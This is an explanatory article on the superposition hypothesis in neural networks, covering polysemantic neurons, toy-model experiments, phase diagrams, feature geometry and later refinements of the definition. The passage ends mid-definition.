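# Superposition in neural networks: how toy-model experiments formed a theory of features

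## Polysemantic neurons and the competing explanations for them

Superposition is the hypothesis that an artificial neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has neurons, with some confusion between those properties as a result. Researchers proposed it to explain why many neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. The hypothesis has since shaped much of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the numbers inside a network produce its behaviour.

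### Neurons, layers and directions

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation. It multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. This function is often the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs fit the data. Because nobody sets the weights by hand, a network can work well while its builders have little idea how.

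For any one input, a layer of *n* neurons produces a list of *n* numbers, its activation vector. It helps to picture this list as a point in a space with *n* dimensions, one per neuron. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of neurons, say 0.8 of the first plus 0.6 of the second. To read how far an activation vector *h* extends along a direction *d*, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

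*d · h* = *d*₁*h*₁ + *d*₂*h*₂ + … + *d*ₙ*h*ₙ

The reading along a direction is the dot product of that direction with the neurons' activations. If two neurons have activations 3 and 1, the reading along (0.8, 0.6) is 2.4 + 0.6 = 3. A single neuron is also a direction, with a 1 in its own position and zeros everywhere else. The network itself computes with directions, since each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of these activations, which is a dot product with the direction given by its weights.

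Researchers can also take such readings with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activation vectors to detect a property named in advance, such as whether a sentence is in French. A probe usually learns a direction and checks whether the reading along it passes a threshold. It can find only what its maker thought to look for. Many researchers have the more ambitious aim of explaining a network by its parts, without a list of expected concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes how this would work for an engine or a piece of software. An investigator breaks the object into components, forms hypotheses about what each one does, and then tests them. The procedure depends on choosing the right components. Neurons were the obvious candidates, and early work on them drew on the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which treats the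 individual nerve cell as the basic unit of the nervous system.

### A neuron for cats and cars

For some neurons the plan works very well. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs of the ImageNet collection. They found neurons that detect curves at a particular angle, and they offered seven lines of evidence for that description. Images synthesised to excite such a neuron contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite it most. When the researchers rotated those photographs, the neuron's response gradually faded and the detector for the next angle took over. They even set the weights by hand, following their own account of how the detector works, and got something that behaved much like the original. A property of the input that the network represents is a feature, and here one neuron corresponds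 to one feature. (Even so, Olah and colleagues did not rule out that something else occasionally sets a curve detector off.)

Other neurons cannot be described this way. Unit 55 in layer mixed4e, the standard example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and other colleagues had already reported it in *Feature Visualization* (2017), where the animal faces included foxes. Neurons like this are called polysemantic.

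A neuron is not polysemantic just because it responds to things that look different. InceptionV1 also contains a neuron for various balls and another for dog heads seen from any side, and a short description covers everything that excites each one. Nobody has found such a description for unit 55. Polysemantic neurons also occur outside image models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) remarks that it seems rare for a neuron in a large language model to match a clean feature, and neuroscientists have found mixed responses in biological neurons too.

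Polysemantic neurons make individual weights hard to interpret. InceptionV1 has a car detector that responds to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part. A positive weight from a wheel neuron to this detector is easy to interpret because wheels are evidence for a car. But if both neurons had five unrelated meanings, the single weight between them would stand for 5 × 5 = 25 possible connections between meanings, and its value wouldn't show which of them the network relies on. Adding a third such neuron further along would make 125 possible chains. Olah and colleagues also wanted their accounts of small groups of neurons to be falsifiable, in that anyone who understands a group should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. Polysemanticity makes this harder to test because changing one weight alters all 25 connections at once.

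*Zoom In* also offered a guess at the cause. One layer after the car detector, the researchers expected to find another neuron for cars. Instead, the car signal was spread over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, so the mixing did not come from an inability to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues named this phenomenon superposition. They suggested that it frees neurons for more important work and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, because a later layer can still recover which of the two was present.

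The researchers put all this cautiously. They wrote that polysemantic neurons "seem to" result from superposition, which "presumably" serves to pack more features into a limited number of neurons, and they presented the essay's main claims under the heading of speculation. The caution was warranted, because they had observed one feature spread over many neurons and only inferred that the network spread it because it lacked room. The spreading by itself fits other explanations about as well.

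### Four candidate explanations

Unit 55 may have a single meaning that people have failed to spot, in which case it would not be polysemantic. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, gives "sleekness" as an example. If the neuron detected sleek things, snakes and ferrets should activate it too.

One way to check whether a neuron detects a single broader property is to generate several images at once, adjusting each step by step from random noise to raise the neuron's activation, with a reward for making the images differ from each other. This can reveal a broader property where one exists. In *Feature Visualization*, images made without this reward suggested that a certain neuron detected the tops of dog heads. Images made with it suggested fur texture instead, and the photographs that activated the neuron included one of a spoon with a texture and colour close to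 dog fur. For unit 55, the same method produced cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* describes the results as whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no subtle shared quality.

This is good evidence against a common property, but it relies on somebody recognising the property in the images. A person who had never heard of torque might well think long spanners and door handles were unrelated. It seems unlikely that people have missed a property shared by cats and cars, but this is a real concern for the more abstract neurons of a language model.

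Suppose, then, that cats and cars really are separate features. They might share a neuron simply because the network's features do not line up with its neurons. The idea starts from an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis: each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the amount along that direction gives the feature's strength. With features of strength *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the activation vector is the sum

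*h* = *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + …

A layer with two neurons and no ReLU, so that activations can be negative, could represent cats along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and cars along (0.6, −0.8). The first neuron's activation rises for both cats and cars, so it is polysemantic. But the dot product of the two directions is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so they are orthogonal, and a reading along one picks up nothing from the other. The layer has enough dimensions for both features, and rotating the axes to match them would give one feature per axis.

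This is more plausible in some layers than in others. Elhage and colleagues point out that in some layers the neurons have no special status, because one can apply a linear transformation to the activations, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a network that computes exactly the same thing. A ReLU generally rules this out because it acts on each neuron separately, so in layers with a ReLU there is some reason to expect features to align with individual neurons.

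Results available by 2017 were mixed on whether individual neurons are more meaningful than random directions in activation space. Szegedy and colleagues had found the two about equally meaningful, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues found neurons interpretable more often. *Feature Visualization* reported the experience that random directions often look interpretable, but at a lower rate than neurons. Neurons therefore seem somewhat special, but the features could still be substantially rotated relative to them. The rotation explanation predicts that a layer has no more features than dimensions, and that some rotation separates them all completely.

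Features may also come to share a neuron by accident, because of how training began. A network's weights start out random, so a neuron may begin slightly sensitive to both cats and cars. Training may then strengthen both sensitivities, since each is useful and the two rarely clash. AISafety.info mentions later work on such "incidental" polysemanticity. If this explanation is right, polysemantic neurons should appear even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own, and two networks trained from different random weights should combine different features in their neurons. The car circuit in InceptionV1 is weak evidence against it, because the network already had a pure car neuron, but an accident one layer later would look the same.

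In the superposition explanation, by contrast, features share neurons because the network has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially, roughly as *e*^(*Cn*) according to AISafety.info, where the constant *C* depends on how much overlap is allowed. A network could use these directions to represent far more features than it has neurons, and most neurons would then inevitably help represent several.

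The cost shows up in the readings. For directions of length one, reading the first of two features gives

*d*₁ · *h* = *x*₁ + *x*₂(*d*₁ · *d*₂)

The last term is interference, a false signal that comes from the other feature. If the cat and car directions overlap by 0.1 and a car is present at strength 5, the cat reading is off by 0.5. Elhage and colleagues argue that a network can tolerate this interference when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Two overlapping features are then rarely active together, and a ReLU can remove small false signals.

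On the superposition account, a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, so no rotation can give each feature its own dimension. Reading one feature also picks up weak false signals from other features, and features should share dimensions more often as they get sparser. The geometry shows that this arrangement is possible, but not whether training ever produces it.

### Why nobody could choose between them

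Nearly all these predictions concern how many features a layer holds and which directions they point in. Checking them in InceptionV1 would require a list of the features the network really uses, and no such list existed. Elhage and colleagues write that there is no "ground truth for features". *Feature Visualization* admits that researchers had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful ones exist.

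Without the list, most results could be read several ways. If a researcher failed to find a rotation that would make each neuron in a layer respond to a single feature, perhaps no such rotation existed, as the shortage explanation predicts, or perhaps the search was poor. If the features sharing a neuron rarely occurred together, that would fit superposition, but it would also fit accidental pairings, which would survive training most easily where they did least damage. Several causes could also operate in the same network.

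The choice between explanations mattered in practice because each cause calls for a different remedy. If the features are only rotated relative to the neurons, standard statistical methods that look for better axes might be enough. Those methods can't return more directions than there are dimensions, so they would fail if the network had more features than dimensions, and researchers would need a different technique. If neurons become polysemantic by accident, it makes sense to change how training starts. In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a network into a larger one with pure features or to train networks that never form polysemantic neurons, but they couldn't tell which approach was more promising. Two years later, Elhage and colleagues still knew of no unambiguous demonstration that superposition occurs in neural networks, and they set out to provide one.

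The outcome of that attempt bears on a wider dispute about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, complains that most researchers choose problems that yield tangible results over the hard ones that survival may depend on, and that most of those who look at the hard problems see no way to make progress and give up on them. People who share this worry often add that the field neglects conceptual work, which means finding the right concepts before measuring anything. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) had already taken the opposing view. It holds that most fields have failed dismally to make substantive progress without a constant stream of new evidence, and that an attempt to solve alignment in advance by reasoning alone will very probably fail too. Those who agree can add that experiments already produce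 concepts as well as measurements. Superposition is a natural test of that claim because researchers started with a puzzling observation, gave it a name and a tentative explanation, and then studied it experimentally.

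## The toy model that made superposition a definite claim

Nobody had a list of the features inside InceptionV1, so Elhage and colleagues built toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial data whose true features the experimenter chooses. They trained these networks to represent more features than they had dimensions, then checked which features had a direction and which directions overlapped. Each feature's direction is a column of numbers in the trained weights, so researchers can tell whether superposition occurs in a toy model by inspecting its weights.

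### The network and its task

Elhage and colleagues started by imagining a large network with a separate neuron for every feature. Its activation vector *x* lists the strengths of *n* features, and the toy model stores that list in only *m* dimensions and rebuilds it. They generated the lists at random, with three properties they believed real features have. Features are sparse. Most positions in an image contain no dog head, for example, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Features also outnumber the neurons. Finally, they differ in importance. A floppy-ear detector is very useful to a network that distinguishes dog breeds, while other features barely improve its answers.

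In the data, each strength *x*ᵢ is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity. Otherwise it is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. At *S* = 0.9, then, a feature is present on one input in ten. In the basic experiments all features have the same sparsity and occur independently of each other. (The even spread between 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as Elhage and colleagues note, and other distributions would have been just as natural.)

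The network first compresses the list:

*h* = *Wx*

*W* is a table of weights with *m* rows and *n* columns. Column *i*, written *W*ᵢ, is the direction of feature *i*, so *h* is the sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + … that the linear representation hypothesis describes. The network then rebuilds the list from *h*:

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

*W*ᵀ is the same table turned on its side, so the network reads each feature along that feature's own direction. For a single feature the calculation is

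*x′*ᵢ = ReLU( ‖*W*ᵢ‖² *x*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ) *x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ )

where ‖*W*ᵢ‖ is the length of the direction. The first term is the true signal and the sum is interference from the other features. Training can adjust the bias *b*ᵢ. If a feature has a direction of length one, perpendicular to all the others, and a bias of zero, the network rebuilds it perfectly. If its direction has length zero, the network has dropped it and outputs the same number whatever the input.

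The blog post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains why the model uses one table for both steps. If the directions were perpendicular and of length one, *W*ᵀ would recover the input exactly, so it should come close when they are nearly perpendicular. The middle layer has no ReLU because, with one there, *W*ᵀ would no longer be the obvious choice, and researchers could no longer read the whole arrangement off the single table *W*ᵀ*W*. The diagonal entries of *W*ᵀ*W* show which features the network represents, and the other entries show which features interfere.

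Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the loss, a weighted squared error:

*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)²

The weight *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. An error of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the loss for a feature of importance 1, but only 0.025 for a feature of importance 0.1. The loss has no term that specifies directions or rewards overlap. As a control, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear model, the same network without the ReLU.

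### Twenty features in five dimensions

The basic experiment had 20 features, 5 dimensions and importances of 0.7ⁱ, which made the first feature nearly 900 times as important as the twentieth. The researchers measured the length of each feature's vector to see whether the network represented that feature. They also measured how much the other features' vectors projected onto it to see whether the feature shared its dimension.

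The linear model gave each of the five most important features its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the features were. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that keeps the few directions in which data vary most, does essentially the same thing. When every feature was present on every input, the network with the ReLU did the same as the linear model.

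As sparsity rose, the ReLU network began to represent more than five features. The less important features shared dimensions first, in antipodal pairs, where one feature's direction is the negative of the other's, while the most important features kept their own dimensions. At high sparsity every feature was in superposition, in arrangements more complicated than pairs. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed much the same pattern.

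An even smaller version, with five features of differing importance in two dimensions, is easy to draw. With no sparsity, the model represents the two most important features at right angles and leaves out the other three. At 80% sparsity, four features form two antipodal pairs, and at 90%, all five point to the corners of a pentagon.

So superposition requires more than a shortage of dimensions. The linear model and the ReLU network on dense data both had that shortage, and both dropped the surplus features. Several outside researchers, including people at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, repeated the basic experiments, mostly with their own code, and got the same results.

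### Why the ReLU makes such a difference

For a linear model without a bias, and with normally distributed inputs, the loss has a simple form that Elhage and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Saxe and others:

*L* ~ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ (*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as more features get a direction of length one, an effect Elhage and colleagues call the feature benefit. The second sum measures interference, which grows whenever two directions overlap. Both effects also occur in the ReLU network, but in a linear model interference always raises the loss by at least as much as representing the extra features lowers it.

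Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, give a short proof that overlapping features cannot improve on keeping *m* features in perpendicular directions when all features are equally important and their values are as often negative as positive. The improvement over a network that always outputs zero is proportional to Σ(2λᵢ − λᵢ²), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W*, the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its principal axes. Each term is at most 1, reached when λᵢ = 1. Since *W* has only *m* rows, at most *m* eigenvalues are nonzero, so the sum is at most *m*. A network that keeps *m* features in perpendicular directions already reaches this maximum.

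With the ReLU, the calculation depends on how many features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues split the loss into parts for inputs with no features present, one feature, two features and so on. With 20 features at *S* = 0.99, about 82% of inputs are empty, 16.5% contain exactly one feature and fewer than 2% contain more. At high sparsity, therefore, training is mostly about getting the one-feature inputs right. The empty inputs matter only in that they penalise positive biases. When the one feature present has strength 1, the loss on one-feature inputs becomes

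Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖*W*ᵢ‖² + *b*ᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ ReLU(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)²

This is almost the linear formula, except that the interference is now inside a ReLU. If two directions point away from each other, their dot product is negative, so the ReLU turns the false signal into zero and the overlap causes no error. A small positive overlap can also be harmless if the bias is negative enough to cancel it. A bias of −0.1 removes any false signal up to 0.1, but it also lowers the true reading by 0.1. The trained networks compensated by lengthening their feature directions.

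Sparsity thus makes interference both rarer and easier to remove. It is harder to remove when several features are present at once, because the false signals add up and also distort those features' own readings.

Superposition can also occur with functions other than the ReLU. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replaced it with odd powers such as the cube, which leaves 1 unchanged but shrinks 0.1 to 0.001. They proved that with very sparse inputs and enough features, the best improvement in loss is of order *m*³ for the cube, compared with *m* for perpendicular directions, with the same dependence on sparsity. In ten dimensions that is a hundredfold difference, up to a constant factor. They did not prove the same for the ReLU, but their theorem makes it unlikely that superposition is peculiar to one function.

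### Two features in one dimension, worked out

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case small enough to calculate by hand, with two equally important features and one dimension. To keep the arithmetic simple, it treats each feature as either absent (0) or fully present (1). Each is present with probability *p*, independently of the other.

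Let the features form an antipodal pair, *W* = [1, −1], with no bias. The single stored number is then *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the network outputs ReLU(*h*) for the first feature and ReLU(−*h*) for the second. Only four inputs are possible:

| Features present | Probability | *h* | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − *p*)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| first only | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
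| second only | *p*(1 − *p*) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| both | *p*² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The network makes mistakes only when both features are present. Then they cancel, *h* is the same as for an empty input, and the network gets both wrong. No other way of reading *h* could tell these two inputs apart. The average error is 2*p*².

The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and drop the other. If the network always outputs 0 for the dropped feature, it is wrong whenever that feature is present, so its average error is *p*. Setting the bias to *p* makes the network output the feature's average value instead, which reduces the error to the feature's variance, *p*(1 − *p*).

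Sharing therefore beats dropping a feature and outputting zero when 2*p*² < *p*, that is, when *p* is below 1/2. The fairer comparison is with guessing the mean, because a bias is available. There sharing wins when 2*p*² < *p*(1 − *p*), or *p* < 1/3. At *p* = 0.05 the errors are:

- 0.005 for sharing the dimension
- 0.05 for dropping one feature and outputting 0
- 0.0475 for dropping one feature and outputting its mean

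Sharing reduces the error by a factor of nearly ten. (The exact thresholds belong to these particular arrangements. A network that can also fine-tune its biases and weights would move them slightly.)

What happens if a linear readout replaces the ReLU? The stored number *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ varies for two reasons, the first feature and the second, and they contribute equally. Each feature has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so *h* has variance 2*p*(1 − *p*). The share of the first feature's variance that the best straight-line prediction from *h* can explain is the squared correlation:

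[*p*(1 − *p*)]² / [*p*(1 − *p*) × 2*p*(1 − *p*)] = 1/2

The same holds for the second feature, so the linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. The total error is *p*(1 − *p*), the same as dropping one feature and guessing its mean, which is a simple case of the general result about linear models. Because *p* cancels out of the explained share, making the features rarer doesn't help. With the ReLU, the explained share is 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*), which is about 95% at *p* = 0.05 and approaches 100% as *p* falls.

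The example also matters for probing. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear probe can score badly on a feature the network stores almost perfectly, so a low score doesn't show that the feature is absent.

### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues used the same case, two features in one dimension, to map out when superposition occurs. They went back to strengths between 0 and 1, fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, and varied the importance of the second from 0.1 to 10. They also varied how often the features were present, from always to one input in a hundred. At each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. Training could end in one of three ways for the second feature:

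- the network does not represent it
- the network represents it in superposition with the first feature
- the network gives it the whole dimension

They compared the resulting map with a theoretical one. For each combination, they calculated the loss of three candidate solutions, *W* = [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], and marked the solution with the lowest loss. The two maps broadly agreed. Superposition appeared only when the features were sparse, and the boundaries between the regions looked sharp.

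The 0-or-1 example explains the shape of the map. Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance *I*. The loss is *p*²(1 + *I*) if the features share the dimension, *Ip*(1 − *p*) if the second is dropped, and *p*(1 − *p*) if the first is dropped. At *p* = 0.2, sharing gives the lowest loss only if neither feature is more than three times as important as the other. At *p* = 0.05, that limit is 18 times. The region of superposition is therefore a wedge that starts at equal importance and widens as the features become rarer. Outside the wedge, the dimension represents only the more important feature.

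The transition is sharp because the best solution switches from one candidate to the other where their loss curves cross, even though each candidate's loss changes smoothly with sparsity and importance. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. They explain in a footnote that they mean any discontinuous change, not the strict physical sense, which requires an infinitely large system. They found similar boundaries for three features in two dimensions.

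Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. He found a solution missing from their list of candidates, in which both weights settle near 0.71 with the same sign. This can happen when the features are common and both important, and the network then stores roughly the sum of the two features and cannot separate them. He also found that in some parts of the map the best solution changes gradually from one form to another, which explains a blurred region in the original. Redwood Research reported that the map looks quite different with other activation functions. Distinct regimes do seem to exist, but their exact boundaries depend on the details of the network.

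Mapping them can also go wrong if training stops too early. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained networks with 20 dimensions at several levels of sparsity, using three random starting points for each. One control had 20 features for the 20 dimensions, so superposition could bring no advantage. After a first run of 1,500 training steps, Bal still classified about 8% of the features as superposed at *S* = 0.95 and 82% at *S* = 0.99. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. Rare features appear in few training examples, so training on sparse data takes longer, and an undertrained network can look like one with superposition.

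With many features, the change from dropping features to representing them all is more gradual. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 present in each input, and varied the number of dimensions. Narrow networks gave some features directions of substantial length and the rest directions of almost zero length, although all the features were statistically identical. Wider networks represented more of the features, and eventually all of them. The networks represented more features than they had dimensions, whether they dropped some features or represented them all.

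Guo and colleagues derived the width at which the last features enter. This width grows in proportion to *E* log(*n*/*E*), where *E* is the number of features present on an average input. For their main experiment, that gives about 265, up to a constant factor. The same expression appears in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a list of mostly zeros from a small number of measurements.

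This limits how many of the exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions a network can use. It can use them all only if very few features are present at once. If each feature is present on a fixed fraction of inputs, adding features also adds interference. Elhage and colleagues show that the number of recoverable features then grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. If each feature is present 1% of the time, their bound allows about 22 features per dimension, again up to a constant factor.

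### Pentagons and other shapes

Two features in one dimension can only form an antipodal pair. To see what happens with more dimensions, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important, equally sparse features and 30 dimensions. They divided the number of dimensions by the number of features represented and plotted the result against sparsity. The curve fell unevenly, with flat stretches at 1 and 1/2. At 1/2, the features had formed antipodal pairs.

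To look at features individually, they defined the dimensionality of a feature, the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

*Ŵ*ᵢ is the direction *W*ᵢ rescaled to length one. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature *i*. The denominator adds up how far every feature, including feature *i* itself, extends along that direction. A feature alone in its dimension has *D* = 1/1 = 1, each feature in an antipodal pair has *D* = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and a dropped feature has *D* = 0.

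For the pentagon, take five directions of length one in a plane, 72° apart. Seen from any one of them, two others lie 72° away and the remaining two 144° away. The dot products are the cosines of these angles, about 0.309 and −0.809, whose squares are 0.095 and 0.655. The denominator is therefore

1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5

and *D* = 1/2.5 = 2/5. Five features share two dimensions, and each gets an equal part.

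When the researchers plotted the dimensionality of every feature, the points gathered at a handful of fractions, each of which matched a geometric shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

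A network with 30 dimensions contains many of these small shapes at right angles to each other. Features interfere only with others in the same shape, which limits the number of false signals that can add up in one reading.

The shapes follow from the loss on one-feature inputs. If the represented features have equal importance and length one, and the biases are zero, only the interference term can still change. Training then lowers the loss by arranging the features as points on a sphere with little interference between them. This closely resembles the Thomson problem in physics and chemistry, which is to find how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel each other. Several of the shapes in the table are solutions to that problem.

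Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) later supported part of this mathematically in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They derived an exact formula for the loss and found that, in two dimensions, regular polygons are critical points. The loss has no slope at a critical point, so gradual training can stop there, though it may not be the best solution.

The shapes also change with the data. Elhage and colleagues made one of the pentagon's five features rarer than the others, and the neighbouring directions moved closer to its direction. Once the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapsed. The other four features formed two antipodal pairs, and the model stopped representing the rare one.

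They also dropped the assumption that features occur independently. Features that always occurred together tended to end up at right angles or, if there was no room for that, side by side. When there was very little room, the network merged them into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. This fits the earlier guess about why InceptionV1 could mix cars with dogs. It also suggests that the pairings are not random, and that different networks trained on the same data might combine many of the same features.

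Elhage and colleagues were the first to doubt how much of this geometry would survive in a larger network. They wrote that the structure seems in some ways "too elegant to be true" and that there is a good chance it is at least partly peculiar to their toy model. Some later results support their doubt. When Bal put 160 features into 20 dimensions at *S* = 0.99, every feature had a direction of substantial length and overlapped slightly with very many others, and no small separate shapes formed. (Bal reports a dimensionality of about 0.08, but with a formula that omits the rescaling of *Ŵ*ᵢ. The original formula gives about 0.11, close to the even share of 20/160 = 0.125.) Guo and colleagues predicted the loss and the number of represented features in their much larger networks by treating interference as random noise, without assuming any particular shape.

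### Polysemantic neurons in the toy model

The basic toy model shows superposition, but it doesn't quite show polysemantic neurons. Its middle layer has no ReLU, so the neurons' directions are no different from any others in that layer, and features line up with neurons only by chance.

Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a variant with a ReLU in the middle layer as well, *h* = ReLU(*Wx*), using ten features and five neurons. When each feature was present on at least half of the inputs, each neuron represented a single feature, and the other five features were not represented. At somewhat higher sparsity, three neurons still represented one feature each, while the other two shared three features. Once each feature was present on 4% of inputs or fewer, every neuron was polysemantic, and each feature corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

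Changing only the sparsity of the data reproduces what researchers had seen in InceptionV1, where clean and polysemantic neurons sit in the same layer. But the task gives the network no use for the extra ReLU, and Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks avoid its effect where possible, for instance through large biases that keep the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. The networks were also hard to train, so the researchers trained 1,000 for each level of sparsity and showed the one with the lowest loss. A further experiment required the network to compute absolute values, which gave the ReLU a use, and again produced both kinds of neuron.

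### What the researchers fixed and what training decided

Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition itself, and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, would probably carry over to real networks. They were much less sure about the geometry and the sudden jumps between arrangements seen during training. Their best evidence that the toy model was relevant was that it agreed with facts known before it existed. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably more specific and so rarer. Such agreement is weaker support than a successful new prediction would be.

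How far the results carry over depends on what the researchers put into the experiment. They fixed the following by hand:

- There is a definite list of features, each of which is a single number that is never negative.
- In the basic experiments, features are sparse and occur independently of each other.
- There are more features than dimensions.
- The network stores features by adding up directions, because *h* = *Wx* allows nothing else.
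- The network reads each feature along the direction used to store it, and then applies a bias and a ReLU.
- The only task is to rebuild every feature, with squared errors weighted by importance.

Training was free to decide:

- which features to represent and which to drop
- how long each direction is and where it points
- whether directions overlap, and which features share dimensions
- the biases, and so how much interference to filter out

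The experiment counts as a demonstration because superposition emerged from ordinary training and wasn't built in. The network could always have kept the *m* most important features and dropped the rest, and on dense data it did. It learned superposition only when the features were sparse and a nonlinear function was there to remove the interference.

The items on the first list limit what the experiment can show. The compression step is linear, so any feature the network represents must have a direction. The results are therefore not evidence for or against the linear representation hypothesis in real networks. They also can't show that real networks contain a definite list of features.

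Some of the fixed choices also affect the numbers. For example, the network must read each feature along the same direction it uses to store it. Shi and colleagues calculate how much error this adds for a purely linear readout when the features are independent, have equal variance and average zero. For five such features arranged as a pentagon, the total error is 7.5 times the variance of one feature. Choosing the readout directions separately would reduce it to 3 times that variance.

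The choice of task probably matters most for real networks. The toy model has to reconstruct every feature in its input, and the researchers set the importance of each one. A language model learns to predict text, and no one specifies which properties of the text it should represent or how important each one is.

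## How later toy models changed the definition

Elhage and colleagues defined superposition as representing more features than there are dimensions. This was clear enough for their own networks, where they had chosen every feature and could read each one's direction from the weights. Researchers who built other toy models found cases that fit the definition poorly. Some layers had polysemantic neurons despite having more than enough dimensions for their features. In others, the number of features a layer could hold depended on how the researchers tried to read them. They also found that storing many features was much easier than computing with them.

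### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Rotating feature directions relative to the neurons is enough to make the neurons polysemantic. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular features rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the overlap between the two directions is still zero.

Accidents of training can also produce polysemantic neurons, as one of the early explanations predicted. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on small networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. The random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features. Noise, or a training penalty that encourages sparse activations, then kept those features on that neuron. Lecomte and colleagues called the result incidental polysemanticity. They established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed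 it in trained models.

Sometimes mixing inputs in each neuron is a sensible way to compute a result. The product of two numbers *x* and *y* equals ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4, so a small network can multiply them using some neurons that respond to the sum and others that respond to the difference. Each neuron responds to both numbers, although the problem has only two dimensions.

In a language model, a neuron that responds to both "river bank" and "financial bank" may simply be detecting the word "bank" before later layers distinguish its meanings, even though it looks polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) concludes that shared word forms account for most of the apparent overlap in the usual measurements, and superposition for only a small remainder.

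A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition. The toy models of 2022 showed that a shortage of dimensions can cause polysemanticity, but not that it causes most of the polysemanticity seen in real networks.

### A definition with two conditions

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, proposed a definition that leaves neurons out entirely. It refers to a decoder, which is any procedure that estimates the strengths of the features from the activation vector. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

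- **Overlap:** each feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
- **Recoverability:** a single decoder recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance *ε*.

They measure recovery by the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains:

*R*ᵢ² = 1 − (average squared error on feature *i*) / (variance of feature *i*)

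The second condition requires *R*ᵢ² to be at least 1 − *ε* for every feature. *R*ᵢ² is 1 if the feature is recovered perfectly and 0 if the guess is always the feature's average value.

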